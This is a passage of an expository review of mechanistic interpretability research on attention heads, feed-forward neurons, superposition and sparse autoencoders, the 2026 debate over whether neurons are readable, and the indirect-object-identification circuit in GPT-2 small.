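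Later experiments with small models on synthetic tasks supported the link. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) both found that loss dropped suddenly as an induction head formed. However, a model can solve these tasks by copying a label from the prompt, and *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) notes that copying cannot explain correct answers that never appear in the prompt. For example, a model given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" cannot copy "Cairo" from the prompt.

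This is an example of few-shot learning, in which the prompt includes a few solved cases of a task. Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean only few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs summarize the task. To find function-vector heads, they averaged a head's output over prompts for a task, inserted the average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much it restored the right answer.

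Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score overlapped little, and not at all in seven of the models. But heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other, so removing one kind of head can also remove some of the other's effect. Removing the top induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy. When the top function-vector heads were spared, though, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads in models above 1 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, induction heads instead mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters.

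*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reported an apparently contrary result. Ablating a small share of induction heads lowered accuracy by up to 18.3% on ten-example tasks, far more than ablating random heads. The overlap may explain this, since Yin and Steinhardt argue that earlier ablations of this kind removed some heads that do both jobs. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split between the two measures in three more models. It also found that models that gained layers during training, or applied the same layers repeatedly, relied more on induction heads than an ordinary model did.

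Feed-forward layers also contribute to copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested small models on a synthetic copying task and found that removing the feed-forward layer beside the top induction head did as much harm as removing the head, or more. In a 70-million-parameter model, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the feed-forward layer and by 1.41 without the head.

Induction heads might still be a necessary stage in training. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw them emerge around step 1,000 of 143,000, whereas function-vector heads emerged around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out with high induction scores, but no function-vector heads turned into induction heads.

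Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training a 1-billion-parameter model with a weaker training signal for induction. They left out of the training loss every token that could be predicted by copying the continuation of an earlier matching pair (31.7% of the text). This model had only one head with a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 of 128 in a normally trained model, and at the end of training its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower. The smaller number of tokens in the loss does not fully explain the drop. After 5,000 steps, a model with the same number of tokens left out at random repeated sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 13.3% for the model trained without the copying signal.

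On 34 few-shot tasks whose answers aren't in the prompt, the two models were about equally accurate, at 19.5% for the altered model and 20.6% for the ordinary one. Some of the ordinary model's score came from copying, because the right label sometimes appeared among the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues prevented this, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. One strong prefix-matching head remained, so the experiment doesn't rule out some role for induction, but it shows that a model can learn few-shot tasks without abruptly forming many induction heads. There is still strong evidence that induction heads repeat earlier text, but the proposal that they account for most in-context learning in large models now looks doubtful for few-shot tasks.

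### Heads that suppress copying

Copying can also produce wrong predictions. Given "All's fair in love and", a model that copies too readily will continue with "love" instead of "war". McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied a head in GPT-2 small that counteracts this. The head is L10H7, the name for head 7 in layer 10, counting both from zero. It works in three steps:

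1. Earlier layers raise the logit of a token that has already appeared, such as "love".
2. The head attends from the current position back to that token.
3. Its OV matrix lowers the token's logit.

The weights support each part of this account. To test the QK matrix, McDougall and colleagues used each token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent a model about to predict that token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the best-matching key was the token's own. The match was much weaker when they used the representation of an input token as the query. This is evidence against the head simply matching identical tokens, which was a possible explanation because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. To test the OV matrix, they calculated what the head writes after attending to each token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, that token was among the ten whose logits fell most.

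Next they tested how much of the head's behaviour on ordinary web text this explains. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from each of those kept only the part that lowers the token's own logit. They replaced the rest of the output with averages. They then compared the model's predictions with the original ones using KL divergence, and did the same after mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect on the output:

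$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{head ablated}}} = 0.769$$

Copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions. This evidence is unusually broad, because most circuit studies measure a head on one narrow task. However, it comes from a single head in a small model. McDougall and colleagues also found signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium and weaker signs in Pythia models.

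It is less clear why training produces such a head. One possible reason is that it makes the model less overconfident. Removing L10H7's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from underconfident to overconfident.

Copy suppression also complicates ablation. On the Mary and John sentences, removing the three main name-mover heads, which copy "Mary" to the output, leaves L10H7 and a similar head with less to suppress. The score for "Mary" therefore falls by less than the name movers had contributed. This effect is called self-repair, and McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of it in this experiment to these two heads.

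### Successor heads

An OV matrix can also turn a token into a related one. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, described heads that raise the score of the next item in an ordered series, so attending to "Monday" raises the score of "Tuesday" and attending to "3" raises that of "4". The same head handles numbers, days and months. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

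The study found that the pairs share structure, so a head does not have to store each one separately. Representations of numbers contained directions that stand for the remainder after division by ten, which for ordinary numbers is the last digit. Adding and subtracting these directions changed the head's output in predictable ways.

### Heads that raise tokens from irrelevant context

The prompt "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is" makes a model more likely to answer "Tokyo", although the first sentence is irrelevant to the second. In 2025, Niu and colleagues named this effect contextual entrainment, in which a token becomes more likely just because it has appeared in the prompt. They found heads whose removal reduced the effect, and concluded that these heads were largely specific to one kind of relation, such as that between countries and their capitals.

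Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, re-examined that conclusion in Llama 3.1 8B with 19 kinds of relation. For each relation, they searched for the 80 heads whose ablation best restored the logit difference between the right answer and the distracting one, and they ran another search on a mixture of all 19. Of the 80 heads from the mixed search, 75 were also in at least one of the separate sets. On average, the mixed set shared about 33 heads with each separate set, compared with about 6 expected by chance.

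The shared heads also accounted for most of the effect. On the recovery scale, 1 means that ablation exactly undid the effect of the distracting sentence. The mixed set scored 1.46 and the separate sets averaged 1.40, while heads that the separate searches rarely selected scored 0.08. A gentler test, patching in the heads' outputs from a prompt without the distracting sentence, recovered 60% of the loss.

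Removing the mixed set also did less damage than removing a relation-specific set on relation prompts with no distraction. The right answer was among the model's top three 82.9% of the time before ablation, 84.1% after removing the mixed set, and 78.5% on average after removing a relation-specific set. On tests of simple in-context learning, however, removing the mixed set lowered how often the right answer was in the top ten from 66.9% to 61.0%.

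Researchers call a head an "entrainment head" because of what happens when they remove it, so the label explains little about how the head works. An induction head could cause the same error, since "Tokyo" followed the earlier "is". Zheng and Shi acknowledge that ablation does not identify the algorithm involved.

### What a head's name can miss

Before the study of copy suppression, Wang and colleagues had given L10H7 the narrower name "negative name mover" because it lowered the score of the correct name in sentences about Mary and John. Olsson and colleagues had separately described "anti-induction" heads, which lower the score of the token that would continue a repeated sequence. McDougall and colleagues compared the two behaviours across several models and found that heads which strongly showed one tended to show the other. In GPT-2 small, L10H7 ranked highest on both. The earlier researchers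 had probably observed one general mechanism on two sets of prompts.

A head can also have more roles than its name suggests. Gould and colleagues found that a successor head in a Pythia model also helps to complete acronyms, and the translating head in the 13-billion-parameter model also meets the definition of an induction head. Naming a head by its attention pattern alone can be a mistake. Induction heads match prefixes and raise the logit of the token they attend to, but in the model that Şahin and colleagues trained with less incentive to copy, six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered that logit.

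## What feed-forward layers do: detect patterns and write predictions

Attention heads bring information to a position, and the feed-forward layers then process it. An influential account treats each neuron in these layers as a small rule. When a pattern in the input activates the neuron, the neuron raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others. Researchers broadly agree on the arithmetic behind this account, but they disagree about whether a single neuron's rule is simple enough for a person to understand.

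### Keys and values

The account comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out bias terms, a feed-forward layer computes

$$FF(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V$$

Here $x$ is the normalised residual stream vector at one position, $K$ and $V$ are weight matrices with one row per neuron, and $f$ is a nonlinear function. In older models $f$ is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The same formula, written neuron by neuron, is

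$$m_i = f(x \cdot k_i) \qquad FF(x) = \sum_i m_i\, v_i$$

The row $k_i$ is the neuron's key. The more $x$ points in the direction of the key, the higher the neuron's activation $m_i$. The row $v_i$ is the neuron's value, a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Multiplying $v_i$ by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens' logits the value raises.

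An attention head also matches keys and adds up values, but it computes both from the tokens in the prompt. A neuron's key and value are weights that stay the same for every prompt, so they can only hold what the model learned in training. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, but any number of neurons can be strongly active at once.

An invented layer with three neurons shows how their contributions combine.

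| Neuron | $x \cdot k_i$ | Activation | Added to "tea" | Added to "coffee" | Added to "milk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole layer | | | 6 | 8 | 5 |

The layer favours "coffee", although neuron 1 favours "tea" and neuron 2 favours "milk".

### What the first study found

Geva and colleagues tested the account on a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters and 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked ten neurons per layer at random, 160 in all, and collected the 25 training passages that activated each neuron most strongly. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 passages.

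The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 65% to 80% of the passages fitted a pattern. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial. For instance, one neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, patterns more often concerned meaning. One neuron in the last layer responded to passages about television shows. Deleting the last word of a passage changed activations less in the upper layers than in the lower ones, which fits the students' labels.

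This is weaker evidence for readable neurons than it may seem. Only one person labelled each neuron, and the study had no control such as random directions, for which people might also have found patterns. The study covered only the strongest activations, and even among those the students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. One neuron in layer 5 responded both to text about players who "press" a button and to text about staff who talk to the "press".

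To test the values, Geva and colleagues converted each one into a ranking of the vocabulary. They checked whether the top token was the word that followed the passage that activated the neuron most. In layers 1 to 10, it almost never was. From layer 11, the top token matched for up to 3.5% of neurons, thousands of times the 0.0004% expected from random guessing among about 270,000 tokens.

A few neurons acted almost like simple word-completion rules. One neuron in layer 15 had "part" as its top token, and 92% of the 50 passages that activated it most strongly continued with "part", as in "owing in large part". But most predictions did not come from a single such neuron. A typical passage activated hundreds of neurons in a layer, between 10% and 50% of the total. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every one of its neurons, as in the invented example.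 When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was usually a very common word such as "the" or "of".

Layers combined in a similar way. In most cases a feed-forward layer left the residual stream's top token unchanged. When the top token did change, it usually became a third token rather than the layer's own top token. Geva and colleagues suggested that a layer might work partly by ruling out the current top token.

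In a 2022 follow-up, Geva and other co-authors put more emphasis on how value vectors promote tokens. They argued that a value vector often raises the scores of a group of tokens that share a concept, and that the layer's output is the sum of many such updates. On this view, a neuron can have a clear role even if its top token is never the model's answer, so checking only whether the two match would understate how much structure the value vectors have.

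### Gated neurons

Most current models use a more complicated neuron. In a SwiGLU layer, the activation is the product of two scores:

$$m_i = \text{Swish}(x \cdot g_i)\,(x \cdot u_i) \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The first score acts as a gate because Swish is close to $z$ for large positive $z$ and close to zero for large negative $z$. The second score can have either sign.

| Gate score $x \cdot g_i$ | Second score $x \cdot u_i$ | Activation |
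|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11.8 |
| 4 | −3 | −11.8 |
| −4 | 3 | −0.2 |
| −4 | −3 | 0.2 |

A gated neuron therefore has two keys and one value. If the gate is open and the second score is negative, the neuron subtracts its value vector, which lowers the logits of the tokens it would otherwise raise. A ReLU neuron cannot do this, because its activation is never negative. Researchers often describe a gated neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as its two "poles", because different inputs may cause them.

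When the gate is nearly closed, the activation is small but not exactly zero, and these small values can matter. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* examined the negative inputs that smooth functions of this kind let through. Zeroing only those inputs in a small set of selected neurons sharply reduced models' performance on grammar tests. Doing the same to many more neurons outside the set left grammar performance largely intact, even when it raised overall prediction error by the same amount, but did more damage on tests unrelated to grammar.

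### Polysemanticity and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If most neurons are polysemantic, a circuit made of neurons would be hard to interpret even if researchers had found exactly the right neurons.

The usual explanation is superposition, the proposal that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Two neurons are enough to show how this could work. Let three concepts have the directions

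$$A = (1,\ 0) \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.87) \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

If only A is present, the two activations are (1, 0). A later layer can test for each concept by taking a dot product with its direction, which gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. ReLU sets the negative results to zero, so the layer recovers A exactly. If A and B are present together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and both concepts come out at half strength. Two neurons can therefore represent three concepts well if the concepts seldom occur together, as is true of most pairs of concepts in ordinary text. However, each neuron's activation depends on more than one concept. All three affect the first neuron, and B and C push the second in opposite directions.

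Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition, as the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues. A network with two neurons and two concepts could store the concepts along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons would then respond to both concepts, even though the network has enough neurons to give each concept its own. A neuron that seems polysemantic may also represent a single concept that people don't recognise.

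If superposition is common, researchers have to recover the concepts' directions before they can study a circuit. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Training the autoencoder takes extra computation, and it reproduces the activations imperfectly, so it matters whether its features are easier to interpret than the neurons they replace.

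### Neurons compared with trained features

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compared feed-forward neurons with sparse autoencoder features in five models. In one test, a language model summarised the texts that activated a neuron or feature, then used the summary to predict activations on new text. A score of 1 means perfect prediction. In a second test, one of the researchers judged 50 items of each kind from Gemma 2 2B, without knowing their origin, on whether the ten texts that activated each item most strongly shared a pattern. The comparison also covered transcoders, which are trained to imitate a whole feed-forward layer with sparser units.

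| Unit | Prediction score, Gemma 2 2B | Prediction score, Llama 3.1 8B | No clear pattern, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.71 | 0.75 | 36 |
| Neurons, ten strongest per token only | 0.77 | 0.81 | 32 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.78 | 0.82 | 35 |
| Transcoder features | 0.79 | not tested | 23 |
| Neurons in an untrained model | 0.68 | 0.66 | not tested |

Neurons did about as well as autoencoder features, partly because neither did very well. Neurons in an untrained Gemma model scored 0.68, close to the 0.71 for trained neurons, and the human judge saw no clear pattern in about 70% of both the neurons and the autoencoder features. The result weakens the case for autoencoders more than it supports the claim that neurons are readable.

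Keeping only the ten strongest neurons per token nearly closed the gap with the autoencoder. But in Gemma, those ten neurons explained only 16% of the variance in the layer's output, compared with 70% for the autoencoder. On other measures, autoencoders more often split a simple concept, such as words beginning with S, over several features, but they were better at separating properties that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession. Ye and colleagues found the separation score unstable, however.

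The methods also found mostly different things, despite their similar scores. Only 5.7% of Gemma's neurons had a close match among the transcoder's features, and 66% of the transcoder's features resembled no neuron. The comparison cannot show whether the transcoder separated concepts that the neurons mix or learned features that the model does not use.

For circuits, a more relevant test is how few units can reproduce a behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, ran this test on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the logit difference, kept the top ones and mean-ablated the rest. About 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly on held-out sentences, and ablating those neurons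 removed almost all of it. Circuits made of autoencoder features were of similar size.

Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders largely because they treated the numbers in the feed-forward layer's output, after the multiplication by $V$, as neurons. Those numbers are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no preferred axes, whereas the hidden units do because the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. Using the hidden units instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a more accurate way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with autoencoders.

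A small circuit is easier to study, but its individual neurons may not be interpretable. The sentences also came from four simple templates. Subject-verb agreement is a narrow choice between two tokens, and mean ablation preserves the average activity that the model needs for everything else.

### Goodfire's claim that neurons are already readable

In October 2026 the argument reached a much wider public. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition, including evidence from *Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-authored. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability research startup with a commercial interest in the question. OpenAI has discussed acquiring Goodfire or forming a partnership with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

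The essay reinterprets two classic examples. It argues that the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape that both have. *Zoom In* had also described a car feature that seemed to spread into several dog neurons, apparently to save space. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network reads that combination, so it cannot be a storage scheme. The essay instead proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern and adds related ones during training. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron responds to an arbitrary mixture of inputs.

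From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, the essay estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The essay is a working hypothesis, and its figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job. An earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so the two figures can't be compared directly to measure progress.

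Reactions were divided. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises three researchers' objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

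These objections came before Goodfire published its systematic measurements. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reported on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each feed-forward layer consists of many smaller ones, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Three of the company's main results were:

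| Test | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each run | Loss rises by 2.9% | The unmodified model |
| Predict from a written description whether a neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy | Random text |
| Simulate a neuron's strong activations, token by token, from its description | Recovers 73% of the damage from ablating it | The most damage that could be restored |

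If the model's loss were 2.0, a rise of 2.9% would mean that the actual next token got about 6% less probability on average. A different set of neurons is weak each time, so the test does not show that 92.2% of them are unnecessary. A particular skill can also suffer greater damage even when the average loss rises only slightly, as the experiments on grammar illustrate.

AI agents wrote the descriptions after running experiments on each neuron. They described one neuron, for example, as firing on the percent sign in "the 1%" when the text is about inequality. Random text is an easy comparison for such a neuron, because even the vague description "economics" would distinguish most passages where it fires from random ones. A harder test would use other passages about wealth, in which the neuron does not fire. The simulation is more demanding because it has to predict the activation strength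 correctly at each token, but it covers only strong activations.

To count a neuron's functions, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused it to fire and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar cases. Most neurons had a single group, or one group that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some were polysemantic. Tigges and colleagues conclude that a neuron's important activations usually serve a few functions that a short description can cover, which is a narrower claim than the essay's title.

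### Does the result hold for other models and texts?

Goodfire's figures for sparsity came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model needed per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%.

Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number also rose with size in the other three families of non-mixture-of-experts models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1. Explaining a whole prediction neuron by neuron would therefore involve more neurons in a larger model, even if every neuron were readable. The 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found are compatible with this, because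 they explain only the choice between two verb forms.

The group also found that Goodfire had left one part of the model untouched, a shared expert that runs on every token. Counting that expert, Goodfire's procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%. The model is still sparse by this measure, but less so than the 7.8% figure suggests.

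Part of the apparent neatness may come from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the router's sorting. The group has not yet repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, or tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

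Another open question is which texts a description has to cover. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that an explanation is useful only if it predicts more than a reader could guess from the prompt, and calls for tests on gibberish, newly invented patterns and prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Models are most likely to behave unexpectedly on these inputs, and descriptions based on ordinary text are most likely to fail on them.

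### Judging neurons by what they write

Much of the disagreement depends on whether a neuron's function is defined by its inputs or its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that makes the model more likely to predict "John", both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs but has a single function if judged by its output.

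An automated description of what activates this neuron does not mention John. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so its effect comes from the reverse of its value vector. A description that ignored the sign would get this effect backwards.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that, across most of the model, a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to another layer. Geva and colleagues had seen a near-zero match between keys and values in lower layers, and one explanation they offered was that those layers use a different coordinate system. If the coordinates are mostly shared, as Shone and Dunlap's second result suggests for Llama, early neurons may instead write information for later layers to use, with no direct link to the next word.

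A whole computation can be complex even when the rate of mixed outputs is low. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons selected by their inputs and outputs generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

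## A worked circuit: choosing the right name in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues traced the choice of "Mary" to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. The circuit uses each head at only one token position, so it covers 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

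The proposed procedure has three sub-tasks: find the names, discount the repeated one and output the other. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits with path patching, but the circuit is easier to follow forwards.

| Class of head | Heads | Works at | Attends to | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | "went" | first "John" | that the previous token was "John" |
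| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | second "John" | first "John" | where the first "John" is |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | second "John" | "went" | where the first "John" is |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | "to" | second "John" | a signal that lowers attention to the first "John" |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | "to" | "Mary" | a higher score for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | "to" | "Mary" | a lower score for "Mary" |
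| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | "to" | mostly names | little, unless the name movers are missing |

The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject of the second clause, John.

### Detecting the repeated name

At "went", the two previous-token heads attend one position back and copy the identity of "John". When "John” appears again, the induction heads match this copied information and attend to "went". The duplicate-token heads attend directly from the second "John" to the first. Wang and colleagues found the induction and duplicate-token heads by patching paths into the values of the S-inhibition heads, and the previous-token heads by patching paths into the keys of the induction heads.

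They then checked whether the heads behave the same way outside these sentences, using sequences of 100 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. L2H2 and L4H11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads. L5H5 and L6H9 were among the five strongest heads for the induction pattern, and L0H1 and L3H0 were among the three that attended most to an earlier copy of the current token. The results for the other three heads were less clear. L0H10 did not stand out, and L5H8 and L5H9 spread their attention over several tokens. Wang and colleagues included them because they affect the S-inhibition heads' keys.

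An induction head at the second "John" would normally raise the score of "went", but in this circuit the important part of its output is the location of the first "John". Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads with outputs from sentences where the repeated name stood elsewhere. The logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place caused less than 8% of that drop. They did not establish how an induction head encodes a location, or check the duplicate-token heads' weights.

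### Discounting the repeated name

At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads put an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second "John" and copy information from that position. Their output feeds into the name movers' queries. When Wang and colleagues patched this path using values from sentences with three unrelated names, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

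The signal could identify what to avoid by name ("John") or by position (the second of the two names). To distinguish these possibilities, Wang and colleagues ran the model on the original sentence but replaced the outputs of the S-inhibition heads with their outputs from altered sentences. Anna and Tom below stand for any two unrelated names.

| Source of the S-inhibition outputs | Name to avoid | Place to avoid | Logit difference |
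|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | John | second | 3.55 |
| Anna and Tom … Tom | unrelated | second | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary | Mary | second | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John | John | first | −0.99 |
| Tom and Anna … Tom | unrelated | first | −1.96 |
| Mary and John … Mary | Mary | first | −3.16 |

The results roughly fit a sum of two separate effects:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, s_{\text{place}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{name}}$$

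Here $s_{\text{place}}$ is 1 for the original place and −1 for the other place, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. The place has more than twice the effect of the name. In the fourth row, the signal still marks "John" as the name to avoid, but the model chooses "John" because the signal steers it more strongly away from the place where "Mary" appears. The model therefore uses place as well as name, whereas a person following the three-step procedure might simply delete the repeated name from a list.

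Wang and colleagues suspected that the place signal encoded the distance between the two mentions of "John". Adding text before the sentence had left the logit difference almost unchanged, which ruled out absolute position. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) studied learned features and found that the signal instead depends on whether the repeated name comes before or after "and".

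*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) examines sentences that begin "When John and Mary". It describes a feature at "Mary" that marks it as the second of two joined names, and reports that the name movers use this feature as a key. Wang and colleagues had concentrated on the name movers' queries because they assumed that the keys at "Mary" carried little task-specific information.

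### Outputting the other name

The name movers copy whichever name they attend to. To test this, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first feed-forward layer and multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and the unembedding matrix. This simulates the head attending only to that name. For each of the three name movers, the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. On real sentences, the more a name mover attended to a name, the more its output pointed towards that name (correlation above 0.81).

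Path patching to the logits also revealed two negative name movers, heads that attend to names as name movers do but lower the names' scores. Their copy score was 98% with the sign of the OV matrix reversed, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads reduce the model's loss when it is wrong by making it less confident. The later work on copy suppression described one of them, L10H7, more generally.

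Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers when they ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the behaviour to collapse. A second round of path patching showed that other heads had taken over the name movers' role, and that the negative name movers were lowering the logit difference less than before. For the backup class, they kept the eight strongest heads that did not already belong to another class.

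In the intact model, four of these eight heads resemble weak name movers and two attend equally to both names. L11H2 favours the first "John", and L9H7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its score. Wang and colleagues suggested that the model might have learned to compensate for missing heads because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but they did not test this.

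### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. To test faithfulness, they mean-ablated every head and position outside the circuit but left the feed-forward layers running. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's mean of 3.56, so it kept 87% of the full model's value. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a logit difference of 4.11 for the same circuit, higher than the full model's, when the ablated parts are given values from corrupted prompts instead of averages.

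A circuit can be faithful and still miss much of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one of them. Researchers who find one will see nearly perfect faithfulness. But if they remove that circuit, the model will still do the task using the other one. Completeness tests for this by removing the same set of heads $K$ from both the circuit $C$ and the full model $G$, and comparing their average logit differences $m$:

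$$\text{incompleteness} = \left|\, m(C \setminus K) - m(G \setminus K) \,\right|$$

If a circuit is complete, this gap is small for every $K$. The 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets that a greedy search built one head at a time to make the gap large.

The circuit did well on the random sets and whole classes but failed on the sets found by greedy search. Removing the same few heads from the circuit and the model could make them behave very differently, with gaps of up to 3.09, even though they behave alike when intact. One of these sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Wang and colleagues could not explain why these combinations made such a difference.

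A simpler circuit shows why faithfulness alone was not enough. It had only 13 heads and left out the backup and negative name movers, yet its logit difference was within about 0.1 of the model's, closer than that of the full 26-head circuit. Removing whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete, because the full model had backups that the simpler circuit lacked.

Minimality asks whether every head in the circuit is needed. A redundant head may appear useless if others can replace it, so the test first removes some set $K$ and then measures the effect of also removing head $v$:

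$$\text{minimality score} = \left|\, m(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - m(C \setminus K) \,\right|$$

For example, once the other three S-inhibition heads are gone, removing L7H9 lowers the logit difference from 0.92 to 0.24. Every head passed, but the standard was lenient because researchers could choose a favourable $K$ for each head, and an effect of 1% of the original logit difference was enough. Removing either of two backup heads, L9H0 or L11H9, changed the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41.

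### What the study left out

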